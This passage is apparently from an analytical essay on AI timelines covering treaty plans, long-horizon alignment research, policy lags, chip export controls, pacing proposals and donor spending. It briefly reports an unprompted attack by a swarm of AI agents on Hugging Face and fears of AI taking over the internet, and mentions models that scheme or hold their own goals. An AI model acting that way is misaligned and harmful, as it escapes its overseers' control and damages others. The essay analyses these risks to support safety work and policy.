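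The scenario doesn't allow an indefinite delay because the deal would probably weaken. Arms agreements often collapse, a country could use hidden chips to develop dangerous AI, and better technology will eventually let people train such AI on much less hardware. Alexander says that, by the project's calculations, a hidden program would need more than a decade to become decisive.

The politics of the deal may be harder than the technology. The deal would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these concessions would attract China but probably be unacceptable in Washington, while China would see a deal that kept America far ahead as an attempt to contain it. The scenario also caps the number of robots each country can have. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that this cap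 would be the hardest part to negotiate, because limits based on population would reduce China's lead in robots, while limits based on existing numbers would preserve it.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret program in the scenario would have less than a 10% chance of success, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. One reader replied that China could gain simply by slowing America down, even if its secret program failed. Another doubted that American leaders would accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028, and thought that if they did, they might nationalize the AI companies. *The scramble* predicts that a president will have to make critical decisions quickly in an emergency, without years to build up expertise first. The AI Futures Project can reply that governments in an emergency need a detailed plan ready, but the emergency would have to come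 early enough to leave time for inspections.

Other critics think the deal allows too much progress. One argued that limits on chips won't be enough if researchers can freely publish a much more efficient way to train AI. One of the scenario's authors replied that restricting such publications could make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stronger limits if politicians supported them. The same author thinks Plan S, a much longer halt also described in the scenario, might be better than the deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would likewise stop progress before AI can automate AI research. Its authors don't think developers are on track to solve alignment before superintelligence. Someone who agrees, and who doubts that people could safely use AI as capable as human geniuses, should prefer an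 earlier halt over the plan in *AI 2040*.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that if AI improves more slowly than expected, the deal could delay useful inventions without preventing much danger. Faster progress would be a more serious problem. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project itself forecast a substantial chance that AI would match top experts before 2028. Even if governments had started preparing the monitoring technology that month, it would have been ready between late 2027 and late 2028. They might therefore need to stop the largest AI projects before they could fully verify each other's compliance, relying on simpler checks.

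## Research agendas that need many years to pay off

Most of the plans above rely on safety methods that could be ready within a few years. Some researchers expect those methods to fail on AI that is much smarter than people, so they work on deeper solutions that would take humans a decade or more. If such AI arrives by 2030, they won't finish in time without help. Whether they should continue depends on how useful an unfinished solution would be and whether AI could complete it.

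### What the slow agendas would deliver

| Agenda | What success would deliver | Time needed at human pace | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations and decision theory | A mathematical account of goals and choices that applies to any intelligent system | Decades | Researchers have to find the right concepts, and each builds on earlier ones |
| Full understanding of neural networks | An explanation of everything a model does, including any hidden aims | Perhaps ten years to get somewhere, if it is possible at all | Models contain a vast number of tangled concepts |
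| AI with formal safety guarantees | A proof that a system will stay within stated limits | No standard estimate | People have to describe the limits and the world precisely |
| Brain emulation | Human-like minds running on computers | Until the late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years longer | The data have to come from physical brains |
| Genetic enhancement of intelligence | More capable human researchers | About 25 years from conception | Children have to grow up |

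Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals, make choices and reason about itself. Decision theory, the part about choices, includes puzzles such as what an AI should do when an exact copy of it faces the same decision. Engineers might use a finished theory to build an AI that still accepts correction after rewriting its own code. But no experiment can show whether a researcher has the right definition of a goal. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) defends this work but says it has no hope of becoming practical for decades if only humans do it.

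Leo Gao of OpenAI wants to understand neural networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he argues that this could reveal whether a model is scheming when its behavior doesn't, and would help people predict whether a safety method will still work on later model designs. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior of a language model in terms of more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in models it trains to be easy to understand.

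Gao's field has a long way to go, since every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests its researchers can devise. Gao gives no date and admits that full understanding may be impossible. One reader of his essay would call an approach promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of AI labor as well. Another thinks the goal is unattainable because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind.

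In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets a more modest target, a "brain scan" that would reliably find problems in advanced models without explaining everything about them. In April 2025 he bet strongly that the field would achieve this within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

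A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system stays within stated limits. For an AI that controls a power grid, engineers could define the safe range of voltages, model how the grid responds, and prove that, if the model is accurate, the AI's commands never push voltages out of that range. Proving that a general-purpose assistant is safe is much harder, because somebody would have to define "harm" precisely and model the people the assistant might affect. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has separate sections on defining a system's purpose and on verifying that it works as specified. AI could help write the proofs faster, and a computer can check them automatically, but people would still have to judge whether the specification is right.

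Other researchers hope to add more capable minds to the effort through genetic enhancement or brain emulation. A child conceived in 2028 with genes chosen for intelligence would be about 25 in 2054, so genetic enhancement can help only on the longest timelines. Brain emulation would reproduce a brain's wiring and activity on a computer. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s and cost about a billion dollars. He expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, for tens of billions, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

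Schons thinks the hardest part of brain emulation is getting data on what neurons do. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and the best recordings capture about half of them, for a few minutes, while the worm is held still. A human brain has 86 billion. The field is also tiny. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

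### Serial time and extra labor

Some projects are slow mainly because they have too few workers, while others are slow because their steps must be done in sequence. Suppose a project requires 300 person-years of experiments, which people can do in any order, and three theoretical advances that take six years each and build on one another. Increasing the staff from 30 people to 300 would cut the experiments from ten years to one, but the theory would still take 18 years.

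Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that important parts of alignment need serial work, which he thinks requires somebody to withdraw and think for several years. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work?*, a discussion thread, repeats two of his examples, Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. Hiring more theorists lets a field try more ideas at once, which improves the odds that one will work, but each idea may still take several years.

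AI could shorten the theoretical steps by thinking faster. If AI finished each six-year step in six months, all three would take a year and a half. Better ways to divide the work could also help. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power at once.

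Faster thinking helps much less when the delay is physical. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo written partly with Claude, estimates how long human brain emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. Researchers would still have to grow neurons in the laboratory for months to learn how they change over time. They would then want to test the whole process on a mouse, because scanning destroys the brain and a mistake could not be undone. By the memo's estimate, the work would take six months if almost everything went right and could easily take more than a year.

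That would still be far faster than waiting until the late 2040s, but a year could be too long in a fast takeoff. The author also doubts that spending more on brain emulation now would shorten the wait much. Even a successful scan might add little labor at first, because running one emulation at normal human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

### Nesov's argument for unfinished theories

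Nesov's argument is about work that AI could take over. It has four steps:

1. AI systems that assist with alignment research, or do it themselves, may be able to develop theories that people have no time to finish.
2. People can direct those systems well only along lines of research that people already understand to some extent.
3. Even a very incomplete theory therefore helps, because people can tell the AI to develop it.
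4. Without such theories, humanity would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study.

Nesov concludes that people should make as much progress as they can before takeoff on theories that take a long time to develop, even if they could never complete them. For example, a researcher who spends four years studying how an AI could accept correction might leave behind a definition, a list of cases where it fails, and a test that a better definition should pass. An AI could start from these instead of having to decide for itself what accepting correction means.

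The first step is most doubtful for the theories Nesov has in mind. Alignment theory came last in the January 2026 forecast described earlier, Jan Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, mostly because it is hard to tell whether a theorist is making progress. Wehner gave it 1.4 out of 10 for feedback quality. *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a rougher ranking by a newcomer to the field, also put agent foundations last of ten, with interpretability second. If both are right, AI may become dangerous before it can do much for agent foundations. One reader of the second ranking disagreed, expecting AI to automate all the areas at about the same time once it can do broad exploratory research.

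There is little evidence yet on the third step. Human ideas didn't help the AI researchers in Chen and colleagues' experiments, but those researchers had a score to improve. A human starting point might matter more in agent foundations, which has no such score, though today's AI researchers are also weakest there.

The fourth step assumes that the AI will follow people's direction. One of Nesov's readers, Kabir Kumar, objected that an AI capable of massively helping with alignment might have goals of its own. Another, writing as Haiku, thought people couldn't trust such an AI at all and should concentrate on governance. A half-finished theory gives people something to compare the AI's work with, though it doesn't make an untrustworthy AI trustworthy. The comparison is useful if the AI is honest but lacks judgment, and may help a little if the AI is dishonest.

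### Who would take up the work

Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that AI systems will pursue a theory only if someone with control over them decides that they should. If the leaders of AI companies make that decision, the systems probably won't pursue research those leaders don't respect. He therefore thinks researchers should make their work credible, reach wide agreement on how it would help, and build good relations with the companies, which may want human experts to supervise large numbers of AI agents.

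John Wentworth disagreed that company leaders would matter much. He argued that no company was far ahead of the others, and that if even one sold access to a leading model, outsiders could use it to pursue their own theories. He thought researchers should instead learn the skills they would need to use AI systems well as researchers.

Lucas Teixeira expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models if those models became too useful for cyberattacks or more profitable to use in-house. During rapid progress, even a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders with far weaker systems.

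Wentworth has been right so far about ordinary access. In 2026 Kirgis and colleagues ran their own AI research agents on a commercial model with a modest budget. Theory is also easier than most research to do outside a company, and Wehner gave it 10 out of 10 for depending on labor rather than computing power. But if companies restrict their best models just as those models become good at theory, Jurkovic's advice will matter more. A sensible theorist would learn to use AI research agents and explain her work to people inside the companies.

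### How much value survives early arrival

Charbel-Raphaël, another of Nesov's readers, accepted that a half-finished theory is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines cut the usefulness of slow research by about a factor of ten. His main reason was that, with only months or a few years left, deep theory takes time away from monitoring current systems or coordinating governments.

The table shows how much of its full value a slow agenda keeps at different probabilities of early arrival, assuming that late arrival leaves enough time to finish it.

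| Chance that AI arrives early | If unfinished work is worthless | If it keeps a tenth of its value | If it keeps half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 80% | 20% | 28% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 19% | 55% |

Someone who puts the probability of early arrival at 50% has a good reason to continue even without Nesov's argument, because the late case alone preserves half the agenda's value. For someone who puts it at 90%, the chance of handing the work to AI nearly doubles the agenda's value, even on Charbel-Raphaël's estimate. But to be the better choice, the finished theory would still have to do more than five times as much good as a quick project that is equally useful whether AI arrives early or late. If unfinished work kept half its value, the theory would have to do only about 1.8 times as much good.

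Nesov's title is therefore too strong, because AI arriving early does make slow research less valuable unless AI can make nearly full use of the work people leave behind. Nobody has measured how much use AI could make of that work, and Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten is a guess.

An unfinished theory could even do harm. Charbel-Raphaël worried that agent foundations might be misguided, and that AIs doing research would then inherit its bad ideas and entrench them. He would rather give them less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or ways to verify results. A theory is less dangerous when it is presented with its known failures and rival approaches, because an AI can then more easily find out if it is wrong.

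Charbel-Raphaël also suspected motivated reasoning. Researchers who have spent years on slow theories want a reason to continue, and Nesov's argument gives them one. That is a reason to ask people with no stake in a theory whether an AI could use it, though it doesn't make the argument false. A theorist could also test whether a current model makes more progress with her notes than without them.

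### When to continue despite short timelines

A researcher who expects AI soon should continue with a slow agenda only if she can hand over something useful at almost any point. After five years of work, her written definitions, failed attempts and open questions might save an AI from many dead ends, but it would get little from intuitions she never wrote down. Another reader of Nesov's post argued that the most important things to produce first are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all. The researcher should therefore work first on the part of her theory most likely to fail, even if easier parts would yield more papers.

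The remaining work also has to be something that AI can speed up and people can check. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it, including the AI itself. If nobody can tell whether a completed theory is correct, people have to trust the AI that completed it. That is a serious problem for agent foundations. It is less serious for formal guarantees because computers can check the proofs, but people should work on the specifications now.

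Interpretability depends least on Nesov's argument. Amodei notes that each advance makes people better at finding problems in models, so the work can be useful long before anyone fully understands a model. Brain emulation has the weakest case as preparation for early AI, because a half-finished emulation can't help with alignment and much of the remaining delay is physical. Schons took up the subject mainly to reduce the risks from AI, but AI is developing so fast that he is now less sure emulation would help. He still thinks it would be valuable for neuroscience and medicine.

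Researchers should also weigh a slow agenda against their other options. A mathematician who has spent ten years on decision theory and would be mediocre at testing models may do more good by continuing, even if she thinks there is an 80% chance that advanced AI will arrive early. A new graduate who could do either equally well should usually choose the work that helps sooner, unless so few people work on the slow agenda that nobody else would write down what the AI needs.

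## Policy for early and for late arrival

Laws and treaties can take as long as research, and most do nothing to make AI safer until they take effect. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei expects that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the "country of geniuses" he has predicted. Anyone choosing a policy therefore has to consider both how much good it would do and when it would start working.

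### How long policies take

| Policy | Beginning | Takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Company commits, September 2026 | By November 2026 | About 2 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Legislature passes it, 2025 | January 2027 | 1 to 2 years |
| Audits in Illinois | Legislature passes the law, early 2026 | 2028 | About 2 years |
| The EU's duties for high-risk AI | Commission proposes them, 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | About 7 years |

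The American laws look faster partly because the table counts from when they passed, while the European row also includes three years of negotiation.

Company commitments are the quickest policy to put in place because a company needs nobody else's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who get roughly the access of an employee and check whether a company follows its own safety rules. They had started by November. In late September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company can drop its promises when they become expensive.

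A president can move nearly as fast with emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry without a new law. Reporting requirements take a year or two to put in place. The RAISE Act requires large AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which they can do without waiting for a new agency.

Binding safety standards would take closer to five years. Amodei wants AI regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory tests and the power to block dangerous models. Legislators would have to pass the law, and officials would then have to write standards and hire testers or license private ones. The requirements can also be delayed after a law passes. The EU's rules for high-risk AI, which cover uses such as hiring, were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed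 the first of them by 16 months.

Treaties and new international institutions can take decades, as nuclear nonproliferation did, and so can training a generation of officials who understand AI. Smaller agreements can come sooner. In September 2026, for example, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Suppose a campaigner starts work now on a law that would take effect at the end of 2031. Under Ord's forecast, the law has nearly an 80% chance of being in force before transformative AI arrives. Under the forecast Greenblatt gave before METR's November report, it has slightly less than an even chance of being in force before AI research is fully automated. Either chance could justify the work if the law would do a lot of good, but someone with Greenblatt's timelines should also want a measure that starts in 2027.

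Timelines also matter to the dispute over whether a federal AI law should override state laws. By 2035, a good national law might be better than a patchwork of state laws. But if Congress cancels the state laws and federal rules take four years to arrive, nobody will regulate AI companies in the meantime. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad federal override.

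### An early map of strategies and dates

Siméon Campos made one of the first detailed attempts to match AI policies to arrival dates, soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He split the possible dates into before and after 2030.

If AI arrived before then, he expected one of fewer than 15 existing companies to build it, and thought governments would probably act too slowly to help much. He therefore recommended working on companies' internal rules and persuading their researchers to take the risks seriously. If it arrived later, he expected more companies and some governments to be competing, and China to be more likely to lead. National policy would then matter more, as would building a community of safety researchers in China. He gave each recommendation a probability. For example, he put a 75% chance on a focus on companies being more promising if AI arrived early than if it arrived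 late.

One reader thought Campos underrated governments, pointing out that states fund, regulate and direct work on cyberweapons even though private firms do much of it. Campos replied that only strong rules, such as making companies isolate their best models during training, would cut the risk much, and that governments wouldn't pass such rules unless the public cared a lot.

Four years later, both are partly right. American presidents and Chinese leaders now discuss AI directly, which is far more involvement than Campos expected this early. But the state laws mostly require disclosure and audits, which is much less than the rules he had in mind.

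He also suggested not publicizing the risks widely if timelines were short, because this might draw governments into the race. He noted that this advice held only while governments knew little about AGI. They know about it now, so the advice no longer applies, whatever one's timelines.

### Export controls on chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. If AI arrives soon, China will have fewer chips to train and run it on. If AI arrives late, the controls may have helped China, because Chinese companies that can't buy American chips have to buy Chinese ones, which gives local chipmakers money and practice. Ord warns that by 2035 China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips and could be ahead. He says the White House considered this when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

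As an invented example, suppose the controls add two years to the American lead if AI arrives in 2028 but take one year off it if AI arrives in 2038. The controls then increase the expected lead only if the probability of the 2028 date is above one third. Two officials who agree completely about China could disagree about the controls because one gives 2028 a 25% chance and the other 50%.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed even for the short run. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's new method for training models to reason, at far lower cost, and some observers cut their estimate of China's lag from about two years to between three and twelve months. In 2026 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who see AI as a "normal technology", wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that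 rivals, especially states, can match the best models within months. But DeepSeek itself named a shortage of computing power as a constraint. A short lag doesn't prove the controls have failed, since it might have been shorter without them.

China's chip industry had not caught up by 2025. When American companies wanted to sell hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates, they argued that China would make the same offer if they didn't. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told 80,000 Hours that this argument was disconnected from what China could do. China's lag counts against the fear that export controls have already backfired, but it is weaker evidence about 2035, because China will have had ten more years to build factories.

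Ord's argument also depends on how much of China's effort the controls caused. China was subsidizing its chip industry well before 2022. Lifting the controls now wouldn't remove the incentive, since Chinese leaders know the United States could impose them again. Someone who thinks imposing the controls was a mistake might therefore still oppose selling China the chips today.

Controls on chipmaking equipment deserve more of the effort if AI might arrive in 2035 or later, because they slow the industry Ord is worried about. Amodei supports restricting both chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

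Policymakers could judge the controls more easily if they agreed on the goal, but Toner told Wiblin that there had been very little agreement about it. If China has excellent chips in 2035, controls meant to preserve a lead for three years could still have succeeded, while controls meant to keep China behind permanently would have failed.

### Using the time before dangerous AI spreads

Export controls can limit who builds the largest clusters of chips, but they do little to keep an existing capability from terrorists. As Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class cluster today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years. To stop terrorists from using AI to engineer smallpox, governments would therefore have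 to watch more and more people, and the surveillance would become less effective over time.

She calls the gap between the first model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Governments should use it to prepare. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines that work against many viruses and help power companies fix their software. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of openly available models, or by forecasting a dangerous ability before it appears.

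The buffer starts when an ability appears, so the plan works for any arrival date, provided AI doesn't improve too fast. Suppose hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable computer systems. If the buffer lasts two years, they can start when the first model can attack those systems, but if it lasts six months, they have to start 18 months earlier, based on a forecast. Toner describes buffers of months or years. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate a few months at most, in which case much of the work has to begin before anyone has seen the danger.

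Toner is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive together within a few years, and she says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. A hospital can prepare for hackers who use last year's AI models, but people have little experience preparing for machines smarter than they are.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue more broadly for resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They warn that restricting dangerous models depends on a single barrier, which one cheaper training method could break. They also fear that governments would need ever more power to maintain that barrier, first over openly available models and then over what researchers may publish. They cite cybersecurity as a precedent, where automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person can match. Governments did not ban these tools, and defenders learned to use them.

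The weakness of resilience is its slow start. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it needs Congress to fund it, agencies to cooperate, and a huge number of schools, hospitals and small businesses to act. They also admit that the US government isn't known for organizing this well, and accept that restricting access to advanced models might help for a short time. If AI arrives soon, that time could be valuable, because most of the defenses won't be ready.

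Resilience and restriction can therefore be combined. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommended adaptation as a complement to measures that limit what AI can do. The disagreement is mostly about how long to keep the restrictions. A six-month delay while hospitals repair their systems is much easier to defend than a permanent ban.

### Rules triggered by what AI can do

A law can tie its duties to AI capabilities instead of dates. For example, it might require developers to protect a model from theft by foreign governments once the model can do most AI research. That duty would start whenever such a model arrives, whether in 2027 or 2040, and companies would pay little until then. People with very different timelines can therefore vote for the same law.

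Amodei's views changed in roughly this way. In 2023 and 2024 he thought detailed laws might miss the real dangers, so Anthropic supported transparency first. By June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown how dangerous AI could be in cyberattacks, he wanted binding tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

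Waiting for a trigger can leave too little time to respond. If security against foreign governments takes two years to build, a company that starts building it only when its model becomes dangerous will have to either stop work for two years or break the law. The rule should include an earlier trigger that requires companies to start preparing. Amodei himself worried that the policies governments were starting to adopt in mid-2026 were at least a year behind the technology.

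People also have to agree that AI has reached the trigger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks disputes about whether a model is too dangerous are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so crude. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, because he trusts companies even less to judge their own. But to slow AI down, the AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research. Inspectors could measure computing power without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is.

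### Buying more time

Policies can also change the arrival date. An extra year is worth most if AI would otherwise come soon. A one-year delay would give someone who expects AI in two years 50% more time to prepare, and someone who expects it in 19 years about 5% more. If each doubling of preparation time does the same amount of good, the delay is worth about eight times as much in the early case.

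A delay also gives slow policies time to take effect. If AI would otherwise match top experts at the end of 2027, a year's delay would let Illinois begin its audits and the EU enforce the last of its postponed duties before AI reaches that level.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early for a slowdown, as Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI responded that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort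 to manage risks*.

By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development immediately, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

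He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he thinks even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed starting with embedded evaluators, then having companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and finally coordinating with governments such as China's.

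The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but the US and Chinese governments, which matter most, did not. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into proposals for American law. One would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Lifland estimated how much time such measures would gain.

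| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain models. For the longer period, Lifland also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Even so, the resulting delay would be much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for. If the delay grew in proportion to the waiting period, a one-year delay would require a wait of about seven months for each new model.

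The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day offer is almost worthless. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI companies to a driver speeding through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not slow down slightly. Lifland thinks the offer is slightly more useful, because companies would at least get practice at waiting.

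This reflects a disagreement about how much time safety needs. Lifland thinks it needs many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because AI could do so much good. A modest slowdown makes sense if a year or two of alignment work would be enough, but if the work would take ten years, a 90-day wait hardly helps unless it leads to stronger measures.

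### Ord's moratorium and the risk of backfiring

Ord would rather have a moratorium on superintelligence than a pause, because a pause suggests that work will resume automatically. Under a moratorium, society would first have to decide there was a compelling case for lifting it. He hasn't settled where to draw the line. It could be a limit on capabilities, on how much they may improve each year, or on the computing power used to automate AI research.

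He thinks such a ban could be easier to negotiate if AI comes late. Leaders who can see dangerous systems for themselves won't need to believe a forecast, and mass unemployment could make slowing AI a popular cause. If AI comes within two years, leaders may have to decide before much of this happens.

Ord accepts that a ban could backfire. Companies might keep buying chips while they waited, and many could end up just below the limit, ready to race once the ban was lifted. Suppose five companies could each reach superintelligence within a month of the ban ending, where before the ban only one could have done so within a year. The ban would have delayed superintelligence but made the eventual race worse. It could also provoke a political backlash against AI safety.

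But a long ban might become easier to keep. Investors would have less reason to bet on superintelligence, and researchers might come to see building it as wrong. Ord compares this to human cloning, which most scientists don't want to attempt even where nobody is watching them. To stop companies from stockpiling chips, governments could extend the ban to the few firms that make chipmaking equipment.

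A long delay could also change who builds AI. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that delaying AI from 2027 to 2035 would be a clear gain, but that delaying it from 2035 to 2045 could be a loss, partly because they expect China to be stronger by then. An agreement that bound both the United States and China would weaken this objection, because neither could use the delay to overtake the other.

### Policies worth having at any date

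Reporting duties and embedded evaluators can start quickly. They stay useful if AI arrives late, because governments will need years of records to write better laws. They also appeal to people with opposing views of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people who expect AI to be an ordinary technology and people who don't both support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the US government has taken no concrete action on these.

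Better defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks are also safe choices. Stockpiled masks help whether a virus comes from a laboratory or a bat, and secure computers help a hospital even if AI progress stalls. These defenses should get priority over those that are useful only against one kind of AI.

The tools the July letter asks for would also help whenever AI arrives, though they take time to develop. If AI comes soon, governments could use them in an emergency deal like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, and if it comes late, they could use them to enforce a moratorium. Some don't need advanced technology. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union cut up bombers on the ground so that the other side could see the destruction from the air. Ord thinks negotiators find ideas like that only after working on the problem for a long time, and that many people who call AI agreements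 impossible to verify have thought about verification for less than a day.

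## How fast philanthropists should spend

Donors can usually give more later by investing their money now, a strategy called patient giving. Researchers can't save their working hours in this way. The risk for donors is that advanced AI arrives before they give, leaving them with a large fund and little to spend it on.

### The case for patience

At a 7% annual return, $1 million doubles in about ten years and grows to $29 million in fifty. Much of the theory of when a donor should wait comes from the Oxford economist Philip Trammell. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), he studied two donors who support the same cause but discount the future at different rates.

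When donors to a shared cause differ in patience, they divide the spending sharply by time, because each benefits from whatever the other funds. If they were two households buying things for themselves, the less patient one would only spend somewhat faster. In Trammell's simplest case, the impatient donor pays for everything before a certain date and the patient donor pays for everything after it. If the patient donor gave early, she would add to projects that already had plenty of money and have less for the later years, which the impatient donor neglects. The impatient donor can exploit this by spending even faster, since she knows the patient donor will pay later.

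A patient donor's wait before spending can be extremely long. In a discussion of *The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell considered a perfectly patient donor and an ordinarily impatient one who start with equal funds and support the same narrow cause. He thought the patient donor should start spending after about fifty years. For a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general, he suggested about a thousand years, though he added that her fund would probably not last that long.

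80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* raises two worries about waiting to spend. Humanity might destroy itself first, or people might become so rich that philanthropy can no longer do much good. Advanced AI could bring about either within a few years.

### Adding the chance that AI arrives

Suppose a donor's money becomes useless once transformative AI arrives. Waiting a year then multiplies the expected value of her fund by

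(1 + return) × (1 − yearly chance of arrival)

If a philanthropist earns a 7% return by waiting and there is a 6% chance that AI arrives in the meantime, the expected value of waiting is 1.07 × 0.94 = 1.006 times that of spending now, a gain of about 0.6%. With a 15% chance of arrival, it is 1.07 × 0.85 = 0.91 times, a loss of 9%. At a 7% return, the break-even chance is about 6.5%.

Ord gives a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, or about 4.4% a year. Greenblatt's forecast from before METR's November report implies that if AI research hasn't been fully automated by September 2028, the chance that it will be is about 15% a year. The table shows the expected value of a dollar to a donor who waits.

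| Yearly chance of arrival | After one year at a 7% return | After five years at 7% | After five years at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (Ord) | $1.02 | $1.12 | $1.99 |
| 6% | $1.01 | $1.03 | $1.83 |
| 15% (Greenblatt) | $0.91 | $0.62 | $1.10 |

With ordinary investment returns, Ord's forecast slightly favors waiting, while Greenblatt's clearly favors giving now. A donor who could count on returns of 20% a year should wait under either forecast, but very few investments reliably return that much.

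### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that a dollar will do as much good next year as it does today. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, which generally favors waiting, concedes that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

MacAskill and Taylor put the effective altruism community's growth at 10–25% a year. If other funding for AI safety grows at that rate and returns are logarithmic, each dollar does 9–20% less good every year. Under Ord's forecast, a dollar saved for a year is then worth 82 to 93 cents instead of $1.02. But donors may learn which projects work. If they became 10% better at choosing grants each year, that would cancel out the effect of 10% growth.

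The effects of some gifts also grow over time. A training program might produce researchers who train others, so that the work resulting from the original gift increases by 20% a year for a while. That makes the gift a better investment than a stock fund that returns 7%. The effects of a grant to repeat an experiment on a model that will soon be obsolete don't grow this way.

Diminishing returns also mean that a large donor shouldn't spend everything at once or nothing at all. For someone who is the only person paying for something, Trammell gives a standard formula for the share of the fund to spend each year:

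share = *r* − (*r* − *d*) ÷ *γ*

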